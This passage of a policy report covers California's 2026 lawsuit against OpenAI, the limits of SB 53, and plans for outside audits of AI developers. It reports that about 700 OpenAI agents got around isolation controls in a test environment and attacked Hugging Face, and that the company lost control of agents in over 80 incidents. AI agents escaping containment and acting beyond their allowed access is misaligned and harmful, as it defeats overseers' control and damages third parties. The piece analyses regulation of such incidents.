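The attorney general, Rob Bonta, did sue OpenAI on 16 November 2026, but over a July incident in which about 700 of the company's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, both much older than SB 53. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

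OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major lab had identified, and that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the attack. Under the law's definitions, losing control of a model is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm has to come from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also qualify, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to elicit it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents reached five customer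 datasets and, as far as is known, injured nobody.

OpenAI could still have broken its own framework even if no one was hurt. According to the framework, the company runs models in isolated environments with restricted internet access. OpenAI had such controls, but its agents got around them. It is much easier for the company to keep a promise to have these controls than a promise that they will work.

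The older laws also offer stronger remedies. Under SB 53 the state can collect a fine. In the November suit it is asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up profits and pay $2,500 per violation. This may help explain the choice of law, though prosecutors may still use SB 53. When they subpoenaed OpenAI in September, they were also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

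Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the law should have covered incidents like this one. OpenAI had opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Will outside auditors make a difference?

SB 53 requires no independent check on whether a company follows its framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that enforcement would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Roughly as the paper predicted, the accusations against OpenAI came from a nonprofit that compared public documents. That method finds only breaches visible from outside, such as a missing tier, so it wouldn't have found Anthropic's unfiltered contractor chats.

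The law protects employees who report violations only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal channel. This could matter a good deal, since staff know things that no one could learn from reading a framework. An engineer on another team who notices a problem has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

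Illinois will add an audit requirement in 2028. According to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), auditors will check whether companies comply with their own standards. New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped from the RAISE Act during months of negotiations in which the industry had a lot of influence.

Such an audit should catch a developer that leaves its filters off or skips its tests, but it won't correct a lax threshold, and a company that makes few specific promises will find it easier to pass. Responsible Care's audits had a similar weakness and produced no measurable gain. Developers also have until 2028 to remove promises they don't want audited.

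The federal government may get auditors into companies sooner through another voluntary pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

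All six companies in the accord already have frameworks, counting xAI's as SpaceX's, so the accord doesn't bring in any of the companies that held back. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the six. A common minimum could make a real difference for NVIDIA, which has one of the thinnest frameworks, because an auditor would have something to check besides the company's own wording. The effect depends on how specific the standards are and, because the accord is voluntary, on whether a company that fails its audit faces any consequences.
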